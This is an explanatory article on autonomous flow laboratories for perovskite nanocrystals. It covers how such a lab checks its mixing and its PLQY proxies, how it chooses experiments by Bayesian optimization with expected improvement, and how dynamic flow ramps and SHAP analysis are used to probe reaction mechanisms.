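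Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar advantages in *Large‐Scale Synthesis of Monodispersed Perovskite Nanocrystals via Autonomous Continuous Droplet Microfluidics*. The perovskite nanocrystals they made in droplets had a spread in size below 14% and a PLQY above 97%. They credit the separation of the droplets for the good mixing and consistency, but they also used a surface molecule that binds firmly to the crystals, so droplets alone do not account for the high PLQY.

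### Mixing, settling and drift

An algorithm that learns from experiments relies on the same recipe giving the same result. Equipment faults can change a recipe's result and still produce plausible data. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore tested the 2025 laboratory before letting the algorithm use it.

The team began with mixing, which depends on how fast the droplets move. Pumping faster would also shorten their time in the heat, so the team separated the two effects by using a different length of heated tube for each flow rate, which kept the reaction time constant. The emission changed with the flow rate up to 576 microliters per minute and then leveled off. Below that threshold, poor mixing was limiting the reaction. The 2024 version had a similar threshold, at about 600 microliters per minute.

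The team then fixed the flow rate at 720 microliters per minute and varied the reaction time from 5 to 60 seconds, again by changing the tube. The optical readings leveled off after 40 seconds. Based on these two tests, the team limited the later campaigns to 600 to 900 microliters per minute and 40 to 60 seconds. Without these limits, the algorithm might have learned that a larger dose of some precursor improves the crystals when it only made the liquid flow faster and mix better, and the resulting recipe could fail in another reactor.

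The limits also address a side effect of controlling recipes by flow rate. When the computer speeds up one pump without slowing another, the droplets spend less time in the heat. This should have mattered little in the 2025 laboratory, because the reaction was essentially complete after 40 seconds. According to NC State, PoLARIS varied reaction time as part of the recipe, so its researchers needed a way to separate the effect of time from that of the ingredients. The release does not describe how they did so.

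Another error comes from taking a reading too early. After the pumps change speed, the tube still contains the previous recipe, so the readings take time to settle. The team ran one recipe for 30 minutes and found that the readings were steady after twice the residence time, defined here as the time a droplet takes to travel from the T-shaped junction to the spectrometers, including the cooling section. In the 2024 version, 1.2 residence times were enough, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the team then measured residence time from further upstream, at the junction where the copper solution forms.

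Suppose one recipe on its own gives a reading of 10 and the next gives 30. If a quarter of the liquid in the flow cell still belongs to the first recipe, the instrument reads 25 instead of 30. In the reverse order, the dimmer recipe reads 15 instead of 10. The error depends on which recipe came before, so repeating the recipes in the same order would reproduce it.

To check for such carry-over, the team alternated between a reference recipe and randomly chosen ones, measuring the reference five times. If traces of the previous recipe had remained, the reference readings would have varied with that recipe. The table shows the standard deviations, which measure how much repeated readings scatter, as a percentage of the average.

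| Reading | 2025, one recipe for 30 minutes | 2025, reference between other recipes | 2024, one recipe for 120 minutes | 2024, reference between other recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbance at 300 nanometers | 3.1% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Height of the emission peak | 5.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Area of the emission peak | 4.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

In 2025, readings for the reference recipe varied about as much when it was run between other recipes as readings for a single recipe repeated on its own, so there was no sign of carry-over. However, five repeats may be too few to detect a small effect. The 2025 readings were also noisier than those of the earlier version, and the paper gives no reason for this.

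Noise of this size matters most near the end of a search, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal. If ten recipes are equally good and each reading has a standard deviation of 4%, the highest of the ten readings will be about 6% too high on average. A laboratory that reports its best single reading will tend to overstate its result, and the recipe that produced it may be no better than the next few. Repeating the top few recipes would correct for this. NC State does not say whether any of the 120 PoLARIS experiments were repeats.

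The drift tests lasted 30 minutes in 2025 and two hours in 2024, much shorter than the 12-hour PoLARIS campaign. Over 12 hours, a precursor can slowly react with air or begin to settle out, and crystals can build up in a flow cell. The algorithm would then compare early recipes made with fresh precursors to later ones made with stale precursors. One remedy is to repeat a reference recipe every hour or so. Sadeghi and colleagues ran their 2024 campaigns for a full day on one batch of precursors without intervention, so long runs are feasible, but an uninterrupted run can still drift.

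Temperature changes also take time. In the 2024 version, the largest change took about three minutes when heating and six when cooling, according to the supplement by Sadeghi and colleagues. The software then waited until the plate had stayed within 1 °C of its target for at least a minute before starting the pumps. With a plate that slow, PoLARIS could not have made a large temperature drop before every experiment and still averaged six minutes per experiment. It must have had faster heating and cooling, made smaller changes, or tested several recipes at each temperature.

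### Estimating PLQY in a moving droplet

To measure PLQY directly, a chemist places a sample inside an integrating sphere, a hollow ball with a reflective inner wall that collects light leaving the sample in every direction. The instrument compares the lamp's light without the sample (S₀), the lamp's light that remains when the sample is in place (S₁), and the light that the sample emits (S₂). The PLQY is then

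PLQY = S₂ / (S₀ − S₁).

The instrument maker JASCO's *Absolute Quantum Yields Using an Integrating Sphere* reports readings for quinine sulfate, a common fluorescent standard, of 48,267 for S₀, 22,538 for S₁ and 14,304 for S₂. The sample therefore absorbed 25,729 units of light (S₀ − S₁) and emitted 14,304, so its PLQY was about 56%.

This method needs a sample outside the tube, which would slow the search. A quicker way is to compare the sample with a dye of known PLQY. *ZnX2 mediated post-synthetic transformation of zero dimensional Cs4PbBr6 nanocrystals for opto-electronic applications* uses the area E of the emission peak, the absorbance A at the wavelength of the lamp, and the refractive index n of the solvent:

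PLQY = PLQY_ref × (E / E_ref) × (A_ref / A) × (n / n_ref)².

The subscript "ref" marks the values for the dye. When the lamp and solvent stay the same, only E and A vary, so the ratio E/A is enough to rank the samples. Flow cells can supply both numbers within seconds.

Absorbance compares the light that passes through pure solvent, I₀, with the light that passes through the sample, I: A = log₁₀(I₀/I). The sample absorbs a fraction 1 − 10⁻ᴬ of the incoming light. At low absorbance, that fraction is nearly proportional to A, so E/A is a good measure of relative efficiency. The study just mentioned kept absorbance below 0.1 for its samples and dyes. Above that level, absorbance grows much faster than the light absorbed, so E/A makes a concentrated sample look less efficient than it is.

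A narrow tube helps with this. The tube in the flow cells was about 1 millimeter wide inside, compared with 10 millimeters for a standard laboratory cell, so the same liquid has about a tenth of the absorbance. A narrow tube also weakens the signal, so the team used a slightly wider tube in the flow cells than in the reactor.

The 2024 version of the copper laboratory used the height of the emission peak as its PLQY proxy. For the 2025 version, Sadeghi and colleagues combined the peak's area with the absorbance at 300 nanometers, which accounts for differences in how much light the samples absorb. Peak height does not account for this, so it rises when a recipe makes either better crystals or more of them. In 2024, more copper iodide raised both the amount of product and the peak height. More oleylamine, another surface molecule, increased the amount of product but lowered the peak, so the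 crystals had clearly become worse.

The team checked each proxy against a benchtop instrument. They first confirmed that the flow cells and the instrument recorded matching spectra for the same crystals, then found that the proxy was linearly related to directly measured PLQY. In 2025 this relation held both for crystals straight from the reactor and for purified ones. A linear relation is enough for a search even if the proxy values are wrong. If every value is half the true PLQY, the same recipe still ranks first. In 2025 the best proxy value was 31.5%, while the best crystals had a PLQY of about 61% after purification.

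### How a biased proxy misleads the search

A proxy does harm when its error varies between recipes, as the three invented recipes below illustrate. The calculation assumes that 100 photons reach each sample and that the crystals do not reabsorb the light they emit.

| Recipe | True PLQY | Absorbance | Photons absorbed | Photons emitted | Photons emitted divided by absorbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
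| A | 50% | 0.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 83 |
| B | 40% | 0.6 | 74.9 | 30.0 | 50 |
| C | 45% | 0.1 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 93 |

Recipe A has the highest PLQY. A search for the most emitted light would select B, which has the lowest PLQY but the most material. A search that divided emission by absorbance would select C, because that ratio understates the PLQY of more concentrated samples. Dividing photons emitted by photons absorbed ranks the three recipes correctly.

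An algorithm makes such errors worse because it keeps returning to whatever scores well. A chemist who tests 120 recipes from a fixed plan gets some misleading readings among many sound ones. But if concentration raises the score without any gain in efficiency, an algorithm will choose more and more concentrated recipes and may never explore the region with the best crystals. The search can also move beyond the recipes the researchers used to check the proxy, into conditions where the linear relation no longer holds.

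Another problem is that crystals in concentrated samples can reabsorb the light that other crystals emit. *Liquid–Liquid Interface-Based Thiocyanate Surface Treatment for Bright and Stable CsPbBr3 Nanocrystals* describes diluting a lead perovskite to one part in 20 of solvent to limit this effect. Droplets in a closed tube are harder to dilute. Cesium copper iodide is less vulnerable because it emits at around 450 nanometers, far from the ultraviolet light it absorbs, and many double perovskites have a similarly wide separation. Leftover precursors or dim by-products can still distort the result if they absorb at 300 nanometers, because they raise the absorbance without adding any emission. A recipe that produces good crystals and a lot of waste therefore gets a low score.

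A proxy that works for cesium copper iodide may also fail for double perovskite nanoplatelets. The copper crystals' emission peak stayed at 450 nanometers whatever the recipe, so the spectrometer always measured the same color, but the color of the nanoplatelets from Brown changed with the amount of bismuth. Spectrometers are more sensitive to some wavelengths than to others, so without a correction, the algorithm could rate a recipe higher just because the detector is more sensitive to its color. Measuring peak height would also bias the algorithm toward narrow emission, because a broad band spreads the same number of photons over more wavelengths.

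The remedy is to measure some of the crystals, including the best one, on a benchtop instrument, choosing samples that differ in color, concentration and brightness. NC State does not say which optical reading PoLARIS used to measure brightness, or how the team checked it.

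## Choosing the next experiment

Once a laboratory can make and score a crystal within minutes, an algorithm has to choose the next recipe. NC State describes this part of PoLARIS only as "closed-loop experiment selection" and does not name the algorithm. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) describes Bayesian optimization as the most widely used method in self-driving laboratories. This method chooses experiments using a statistical model's predictions and the uncertainty in those predictions. The group's 2025 copper iodide laboratory used Bayesian optimization and is a good example of how such a search works, but PoLARIS may have used a different method.

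*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the problems that suit this method. Each experiment is slow or expensive, so researchers can run at most a few hundred. A recipe usually has no more than 20 settings, and no known formula predicts the result. A 120-experiment search for bright nanoplatelets fits this description.

The loop has five steps:

1. Make and measure a set of starting recipes spread across the allowed settings.
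2. Train a surrogate model, which predicts the results of untried recipes, on all the measurements so far.
3. Give untried recipes a score based on the model's predictions and uncertainty, and choose the recipe with the highest score.
4. Make and measure that recipe.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Steps 2 and 3 take computing time, during which the equipment would stand idle. To avoid this, Epps, Volk and colleagues (2021), who work with Abolhasani, had the algorithm choose the next recipe while the current one was still running, in a computer simulation of one of the group's laboratories. The algorithm lacked the latest result, but the search was not significantly less effective.

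### Spreading out the first samples

Without data, a surrogate model can't predict which recipes will work better, so the first experiments should cover the settings broadly. A full grid covers them poorly when there are many settings. With five settings and a budget of 60 experiments, a grid can include only two values of each, which takes 32 experiments.

In 2025, Sadeghi and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling instead. This method divides the range of each setting into as many equal intervals as there are experiments, and uses each interval exactly once. A plan for five experiments with two settings could look like this:

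| Recipe | Temperature | Cesium flow rate, as a share of its range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120–132 °C | 60–80% |
| 2 | 132–144 °C | 0–20% |
| 3 | 144–156 °C | 80–100% |
| 4 | 156–168 °C | 20–40% |
| 5 | 168–180 °C | 40–60% |

With 60 experiments, the plan includes 60 different temperatures and 60 different rates for each pump. If only temperature turns out to matter, the chemist has results at 60 temperatures, whereas the two-value grid would have provided results at only two.

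The method guarantees good coverage of each setting separately, but not of their combinations. A plan might pair most of the high temperatures with high cesium flow rates and leave high temperature with low cesium flow almost untested. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of how much such laboratories speed up research, describes two more drawbacks. The chemist must fix the number of experiments in advance, because stopping early leaves the samples unevenly spread. Evenly spread samples can also use up experiments where the result barely changes and miss a region where it changes sharply.

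### Predictions and their uncertainty

The most common surrogate model in Bayesian optimization is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar recipes give similar results. One common version calculates the correlation between the results of two recipes, x and x′, as

correlation = exp(−Σ αᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

where xᵢ is the value of setting i and αᵢ expresses how quickly the result changes with that setting. If the sum is 0.1, the correlation is 0.90, and a measurement of one recipe says a lot about the other. If the sum is 3, the correlation is 0.05, and it says almost nothing. The model is therefore confident close to recipes that the laboratory has tested and uncertain far from them.

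Sadeghi and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks instead. A neural network is a formula with many numbers that training adjusts until the formula fits the data. Many networks can fit the same measurements. Their predictions tend to be similar near tested recipes and differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions can be used to estimate uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict PLQY proxies for two untried recipes. They predict 29.5, 30.5, 31, 31.5 and 32.5 for recipe A, and 19, 25, 28, 31 and 37 for recipe B. The averages are 31 for A and 28 for B. The standard deviations are 1 and 6, so the ensemble's prediction for B is much less certain.

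Real ensembles are larger. Epps and colleagues built their simulation from more than 1,000 real syntheses of lead perovskite quantum dots, and included the noise and failed experiments of the real equipment. To compare more than 150 ways of choosing recipes, they ran more than 600,000 simulated experiments, which would have taken 7.5 years in the laboratory. Increasing the ensemble from 50 to 200 networks improved the search, but adding more had no clear benefit. The best ensemble used tiny networks, with two to four layers of two nodes each.

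An estimate of uncertainty is useful only if the model makes larger errors where it is less certain. In the simulations, Epps and colleagues found this relation for the ensemble but not for the Gaussian process. The ensemble also led to better recipes. The researchers suggest that a new measurement changes a Gaussian process's predictions mainly near the tested recipe but can change an ensemble's predictions everywhere.

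But ensembles may not be the better choice for every laboratory. *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* reports that a Gaussian process performed best in a similar comparison for enzyme reactions, also with five settings. The two teams simulated different chemistry and used different correlation formulas. Epps and colleagues also warn that their simulated results probably vary more smoothly than real ones, which would favor the ensemble.

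### Expected improvement

The algorithm must combine a prediction and its uncertainty into one score. The most common score is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a new recipe should beat the best result so far.

Frazier explains it by imagining that the laboratory has one experiment left. If the new recipe beats the current best, the gain is the difference between them. Otherwise the gain is zero, because the chemist can still use the old recipe. The algorithm averages this gain over all the results that the model considers possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones. If the possible results follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the average has an exact formula, which *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives in this form:

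EI = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − b)/s.

Here m is the predicted result, s is its uncertainty as a standard deviation, and b is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Here, that is the chance that the new recipe beats b. φ(z) is the height of this distribution's bell curve at z.

With a best result of 30, the scores for recipes A and B are:

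| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction m | 31 | 28 |
| Uncertainty s | 1 | 6 |
| z | 1 | −0.33 |
| Φ(z), the chance of beating 30 | 84% | 37% |
| φ(z) | 0.242 | 0.377 |
| (m − b)Φ(z) | 0.841 | −0.739 |
| sφ(z) | 0.242 | 2.264 |
| EI | 1.08 | 1.53 |

The algorithm tries recipe B, even though B will probably fall short of 30. If B beats 30, it will be by 4.1 points on average, compared with 1.3 for A. If B's uncertainty were 3 instead of 6, its score would be 0.45 and the algorithm would choose A.

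An algorithm that always chose the highest prediction would pick A. This strategy, called pure exploitation, may never test a region where the model's predictions are too low. In the simulations by Epps and colleagues, where the goal was to make quantum dots of a given color, expected improvement did better than pure exploitation. The advantage was fairly small for colors in the middle of the achievable range and largest near its ends, where the model's predictions went beyond most of its data.

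The expected improvement formula is right when only one experiment remains, but early in a campaign it can be worth testing an unpromising recipe for what it reveals about many others. Expected improvement can therefore settle too early on a good region. Frazier notes that planning several experiments ahead is possible in principle but extremely hard to compute.

Epps and colleagues scored quantum dots on color, emission bandwidth and PLQY together. They got worse color when they gave it nearly all the weight than when they gave it 80% and the other two properties 10% each. They think the broader objective made the algorithm explore more. NC State describes PoLARIS as having a single objective, brightness.

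### The copper iodide campaigns

In the 2025 laboratory, Sadeghi and colleagues ran a separate campaign for each of their three sets of precursors. The algorithm could vary the temperature and the four flow rates. Each campaign began with 60 experiments chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, followed by 16 that the algorithm chose one at a time. It used expected improvement to choose the first 15 and pure exploitation to choose the last, because there were no later choices that exploring could help.

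For the third set of precursors, the team also tested recipes chosen at random, with the same budget as the guided experiments.

| Precursors | How the team chose the recipes | Best PLQY proxy | PLQY of the best crystals after purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Guided | 26.7% | about 49% |
| Second set | Guided | 26.9% | about 54% |
| Third set | Guided | 31.5% | about 61% |
| Third set | Random | 17.4% | not reported |

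The guided search reached a proxy value 1.8 times that of the random search. Repeated readings in this laboratory varied by only about 4%, so measurement noise cannot explain the gap. However, the team ran the random campaign only once, and the result of 16 random choices depends heavily on luck. Epps and colleagues point out that random sampling can sometimes beat the best possible method in a single campaign, and that consistency over many campaigns is a better test.

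The comparison also favored the algorithm, because its model had already been trained on 60 experiments. For all three sets of precursors, the guided experiments beat the best of those 60. This is a harder test, so it is better evidence that the algorithm's choices helped.

The algorithm was responsible for only part of the rise from 49% to 61%. All three campaigns used the same method, but people prepared different precursors for each. The best proxy values from the first two campaigns were so close that noise could have reversed their order. The third set of precursors was clearly better, and no choice of flow rates with the first set produced crystals as good.

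Smart Dope, the group's earlier laboratory for lead-based quantum dots, had nine settings and began with 150 experiments chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. In a review, Adesiji and colleagues report that the best of these had a PLQY of 151%, and that the algorithm reached 158% after four rounds of guided experiments. (A PLQY can exceed 100% when one absorbed photon produces two emitted photons of lower energy.) They list this as a 37.5-fold acceleration, which is 150 divided by 4. That figure leaves out the first 150 experiments, although the four guided rounds depended on their data and improved on the best initial result by only about 5%.

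In the copper campaigns, 79% of the experiments were starting samples. The same proportion of PoLARIS's 120 experiments would be about 95, leaving about 25 guided ones. NC State does not give the split or say whether the 120 included the starting samples.

Random sampling is also a weak baseline, since chemists do not choose recipes at random. Adesiji and colleagues describe a comparison between 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimization program at raising the yield of an organic reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the program had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments, it found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists did.

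### What "billions of recipes" means

NC State's count of "billions" of potential recipes depends heavily on how many values are counted for each setting. For the same chemistry, nine settings give about 2 million recipes with five values each, a billion with ten, and 512 billion with 20. Temperature and flow rate vary continuously, so there is no natural count of recipes, and a large number of recipes does not by itself make a search difficult.

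A search becomes manageable when similar recipes give similar results. Suppose the PLQY proxy is 12 at 130 °C, 22 at 150 °C and 18 at 170 °C, with all other settings fixed. A smooth curve through these points peaks near 154 °C, which is untested, and most temperatures below 140 °C are probably not worth trying. The surrogate model interpolates like this across all the settings at once, so each measurement helps it predict the results of many untried recipes. PoLARIS can therefore search billions of recipes in the sense that its model can estimate the result of any of them, but it made and measured only 120.

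Other laboratories have tested a similarly small share of the possible conditions. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a robot that looked for better ways to turn stem cells into retinal cells. It tested 143 of 200 million possible conditions in 111 days, and its best cultures scored 88% higher for pigmentation than the best grown by hand.

Even random sampling does better than the huge totals suggest. Adesiji and colleagues give a formula for the typical best result of n random experiments. The fraction F of all recipes that this result beats satisfies

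Fⁿ = 1/2.

For 120 experiments, F is 0.994, so the best of 120 random recipes would typically rank in the top 0.6%. This holds whether there are a million possible recipes or a trillion, because the formula does not depend on the total number.

A good algorithm should do better than random sampling. In the published comparisons that Adesiji and colleagues collected, self-driving laboratories typically needed one sixth as many experiments to reach a given result as a reference method, usually random sampling. If that applied to PoLARIS, its 120 experiments would be equivalent to about 720 random ones and would typically find a recipe in the top 0.1%. Out of a billion recipes, a million would still be as good or better. This estimate is rough, because the reduction ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold across comparisons, and only 40% of the 111 studies they examined reported a comparison.

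Whether a recipe in the top 0.1% is good enough depends on how brightness is distributed across recipes. If a million recipes produce crystals nearly as bright as the best, finding any one of them is enough. But if the best crystals require a very precise combination of settings, a recipe in the top 0.1% could produce far dimmer ones.

The number of settings is a better guide to how many experiments a search needs than the number of recipes. In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, the advantage of guided search over random sampling peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per setting, then declined as random sampling began to catch up. By that measure, PoLARIS's 120 experiments would be a sensible number if it had between 6 and 12 settings.

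### How the search can fail

Interpolation works badly when the best recipes occupy a small region with sharp edges. Suppose bright crystals form only within a tenth of the range of each of three settings. That region contains one recipe in a thousand, so 120 random experiments would have an 11% chance of hitting it. If none of the starting samples falls inside, the model has no data from the region, and the algorithm may spend the rest of the campaign refining a local optimum, a recipe that is better than similar recipes but worse than the best one overall.

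Double perovskites may well have such regions, given the narrow peak at 90% indium in the Brown group's nanoplatelets. In simulations with two settings and a single peak, Adesiji and colleagues found that the number of experiments needed rose in proportion to the peak's steepness. Repeating the campaign with different starting samples would help check for a local optimum. If both runs end at similar recipes, a local optimum is less likely, though both could still miss a narrow peak. NC State describes only one PoLARIS campaign.

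Noise causes a different kind of error. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) explains that the inventors of expected improvement assumed measurements without noise. Suppose the best recipe so far has a true value of 28, but a lucky reading gave 30. An untried recipe with a prediction of 29 and an uncertainty of 1 then gets a score of 0.08, instead of the 1.08 it would get if the algorithm used the true value. The algorithm is likely to pass over the untried recipe, even though it is probably better than the current best.

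The simplest version of the method cannot correct this mistake. It treats every measurement as exact, so a tested recipe has an expected improvement of zero and the algorithm never repeats it. Frazier describes versions that allow for noise, including the knowledge gradient, which scores an experiment by how much its result is expected to raise the model's highest prediction for any recipe. Repeating a doubtful measurement can then be worthwhile.

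When Adesiji and colleagues added noise to their simulations, the number of experiments needed rose drastically for the steepest peaks. Noise also affects which recipe the laboratory should report. Frazier says it can report either the recipe with the highest measurement or the one with the highest prediction. The second is often safer when readings are noisy, because the prediction also draws on measurements of similar recipes. NC State does not say which option the PoLARIS team used.

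A search can also fail because people set its limits too narrowly. One warning sign is a best recipe at the edge of an allowed range. In the 2025 laboratory, the model for the third set of precursors predicted better crystals at higher temperatures, but the range ended at 180 °C. A recipe at 190 °C might have been better, but the algorithm could not have tried it.

With wider limits, the same number of experiments must cover a larger range of recipes, including some that produce nothing useful. Even within the limits that Epps and colleagues used, 4.5% of the experiments behind their simulation gave no measurable result. At that rate, a campaign of 120 experiments would lose about five, and a wider search could lose many more.

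## Finding out why a recipe works

A search for brightness can produce an excellent recipe without showing why it works. A chemist who understands the recipe has a better chance of adapting it to a larger reactor or a different metal without repeating the search. According to the abstract that NC State reprints, the PoLARIS team used dynamic flow experiments to infer how readily the precursors react and which reaction pathways lead to nanoplatelets.

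The abstract and the release leave out the mechanism, which conditions the team varied, and whether the dynamic experiments were among the campaign's 120. The group's earlier work on cadmium selenide, a different semiconductor, gives a better idea of what the method can measure.

### Matching a changing flow to a steady one

The group published that work in July 2025 as *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*. The paper shares five authors with the PoLARIS article. The group made quantum dots, which emit longer wavelengths as they grow, so a spectrometer could track their growth by color.

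The pumps gradually slow down during the experiment, instead of running at constant speeds until the readings settle, so each portion of liquid is heated for slightly longer than the one before it. The temperatures and the proportions of the precursors stay the same, and the spectrometers take readings throughout.

The difficulty is working out how long each portion reacted, because the flow changed while it was in the reactor. Alsaiari (2025), in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the calculation. The computer slows the pumps so that the nominal residence time, which is the reactor's volume divided by the current flow rate, rises steadily:

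nominal residence time = τ₀ + αt.

Here τ₀ is the starting value, t is the time since the ramp began, and α sets how fast the residence time rises. The team used a τ₀ of 1 minute and an α of 0.6, so the nominal residence time was 7 minutes after 10 minutes of ramping. But a portion of liquid that reaches the spectrometers at time t_m has actually spent a time

τ = (1 − e^(−α)) × e^(−αV_d/V_r) × (t_m + τ₀/α)

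in the reactor. V_r is the volume of the reactor (1,113 microliters), and V_d is the volume of the tube between the reactor and the spectrometers (228 microliters).

For a reading at 10 minutes, the formula gives 0.451 × 0.884 × 11.67, or 4.65 minutes. The liquid measured then entered the reactor 4.00 minutes into the ramp, left at 8.65 minutes, and took another 1.35 minutes to reach the spectrometers. The reading therefore corresponds to a steady experiment with a residence time of 4.65 minutes, not 7. Readings from the first two minutes or so need a longer formula because some of the liquid measured then was already in the reactor when the ramp began.

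In 20 minutes, one ramp covered residence times from 1 to about 8.5 minutes. A single steady experiment at 4.65 minutes would have taken 18.6 minutes, assuming that readings settle after four residence times, and would have used nearly as much liquid.

NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* compares the change to switching from a snapshot to a movie. However, the spectrometers stay at the outlet, so each measurement is of a different portion of liquid. Together, the measurements show how the reaction progresses only if every portion started out alike. If a precursor slowly spoiled in its syringe, the spoilage could look like an effect of reaction time.

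### How well the readings match

The calculation assumes plug flow, in which each portion of liquid moves through the tube without mixing with the liquid ahead or behind. To test this, the team abruptly changed the amount of dye entering the reactor and measured how sharp the change still was at the outlet. Engineers express the result as a Bodenstein number, and values above 100 indicate nearly ideal plug flow. The reactor's Bodenstein number was 302 at a residence time of half a minute and 217 at 9 minutes.

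In the formula the team fitted to the dye readings, those scores mean residence times varied by about 8% and 10% (one standard deviation). For a residence time of 4.65 minutes, that is roughly 25 seconds, so readings a few seconds apart come from largely the same mixture. The cadmium selenide reactor carried a single stream through a coiled tube, while PoLARIS uses droplets, which should keep neighboring portions apart more effectively.

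The team also compared ramp readings with 21 steady experiments under matching conditions. The root-mean-square difference in emission wavelength was 4.1 nanometers, less than 5% of the range the team explored, and the largest difference was 8.8 nanometers. When the team repeated one steady experiment nine times, the standard deviation was 1.2 nanometers, and for repeated ramps it was about 1.9. Both are smaller than the 4.1-nanometer difference, so matching ramp readings to steady experiments seems to add some error.

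The ramp gave the longer wavelength in 17 of the 21 pairs, and the average shift across all 21 was 2.6 nanometers. The crystals in the ramps may have reacted for longer than the formula implies, or the precursors may have differed from day to day. A shift this small hardly matters to a chemist who wants a certain color, but it matters more for measuring reaction speed. After five minutes of reaction in one ramp, the wavelength was rising by about 5 nanometers per minute, so a shift of 2.6 nanometers corresponds to about half a minute of reaction.

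To see whether the method works for other materials, the team ran a ramp with indium phosphide quantum dots and compared it with two steady experiments. The readings matched, but two points are weak evidence for a general claim, and neither material is a perovskite.

### Tenfold or a hundredfold

NC State says the dynamic method produced at least 10 times as much data in the same time. *A Data-Rich Self-Driving Fluidic Lab for Accelerated Development of Colloidal Quantum Dots* (Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract from three months earlier, reports an increase of over a hundredfold. The figures probably differ because the two sources define a piece of data differently.

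The tenfold figure comes from 15 ramps, each with a different combination of temperatures and precursor ratios. The team kept only one reading for every half minute of residence time, 234 in all, and calculated how long steady experiments would take to cover the same conditions. The conference abstract does not define its unit, but counting every reading can easily give a figure above 100.

| What is counted | Steady experiments | Ramps | Gain |
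|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to cover 234 conditions | 4,414 minutes | 360 minutes | 12-fold |
| Liquid needed to cover 234 conditions | 1,046 milliliters | 67 milliliters | 16-fold |
| Readings in the same time, one every 10 seconds, according to Alsaiari | 15 | 720 | 48-fold |
| Readings in about 20 minutes, one every 10 seconds | 1 | 120 | 120-fold |

The lower figure is more meaningful, but it also depends on the team's choices. Keeping one reading per minute of residence time would have roughly halved it. The calculation also assumes that a steady experiment needs four residence times to settle, although two were enough in the group's copper iodide laboratory. With two, the gain would be about 6-fold in time and 8-fold in liquid.

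Readings along one ramp are also less informative than the same number of separate experiments. In one ramp, the wavelength changed by 0.7 nanometers over the last half minute of residence time, less than the scatter between repeats. And the 15 ramps tested only 15 combinations of temperatures and precursor ratios, as many as 15 steady experiments would have. The extra data describe the effect of reaction time in great detail but add much less about the other settings.

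The ramp data were still useful for prediction. The team trained a surrogate model on them and used it to generate recipes for four colors. The first attempts missed their target wavelengths by 1.6 to 4.3 nanometers. The ten guided experiments for each color were all steady ones, so the ramps supplied the training data but did not replace the ordinary search.

### What a growth curve can reveal

Detail about reaction time is valuable for studying a mechanism. In one ramp, the emission peak moved from 542 nanometers after one minute to 554 after two, 563 after three, 577 after five and 584 after eight. A steady experiment at eight minutes would have given only the last number. The full series shows that the crystals grew quickly at first and then more slowly, as one would expect if the precursors were running out.

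In another ramp, with 14 times as much cadmium solution as selenium solution, the peak moved 9 nanometers between 3.5 and 4 minutes, then 21 nanometers in the next half minute, then only 5. The crystals may have suddenly grown faster, or the liquid may have contained two groups of crystals with overlapping peaks, and the software may have switched from one peak to the other when the second became taller. The peak was about 60 nanometers wide, broad enough to contain two. Electron microscope images of crystals from before and after the jump could help decide between these explanations.

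A chemist who ran only a few experiments under constant conditions might never have noticed the jump. The ramp showed when to look more closely, but the cause was still unknown.

### Asking a model which settings matter

The group has also looked for explanations in its surrogate models, using Shapley analysis, or SHAP. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among the players who earned it together. Here it divides a model's prediction among the settings of a recipe.

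Suppose a model predicts a PLQY proxy of 15% for an average recipe and 27% for a recipe with high temperature and little cesium. SHAP divides the 12-point difference between the two settings. Knowing only the temperature raises the prediction to 19%, and knowing only the amount of cesium raises it to 21%. If temperature is considered first, it gets 4 points and cesium gets the remaining 8. If cesium is considered first, each gets 6. SHAP averages over both orders, giving temperature 5 points and cesium 7. Repeating this for many recipes gives a ranking of the settings by their typical effect.

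Sadeghi and colleagues applied the method to the models of their copper iodide laboratory. The cesium precursor, the temperature and the copper precursor ranked highest for all three sets of precursors. With the third set, which produced the best crystals, the predicted PLQY proxy rose with less cesium, higher temperatures, more copper and more zinc iodide. Extra solvent made little difference. With the first set, zinc iodide hardly mattered.

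The ranking describes the model, which the team trained on 60 experiments per set, and it can be wrong about which ingredient matters. The settings were pump speeds, and each syringe contained several chemicals. In the third set, oleic acid made up about 18% of the cesium solution by volume but only 3% of the copper solution, so slowing the cesium pump also removed much of the acid. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the benefit to using less cesium, because earlier studies of lead perovskites found that too much of it starts side reactions. They may be right, but using less acid could have produced the same ranking. A separate pump for oleic acid would let the team vary the acid and cesium independently.

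A ranking also depends on how widely each setting varied. The copper laboratory varied reaction time only between 40 and 60 seconds, so time could have had little influence. In the cadmium selenide work, residence time ranged from 1 to 8.5 minutes, and Alsaiari lists it among the strongest influences on emission wavelength, along with cadmium dilution and reactor temperature. The strongest influences on the width of the emission peak were reactor temperature and the dilution of the two precursors. So a setting can rank low in one study and high in another even if its chemical role is the same in both.

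### From a ranking to a reaction pathway

SHAP measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each setting. Chemists usually want more than that from a mechanism, beginning with a rate law, a formula for the speed of a reaction at any concentration and temperature. When two substances A and B react in a single step, the rate law is

rate = k[A][B],

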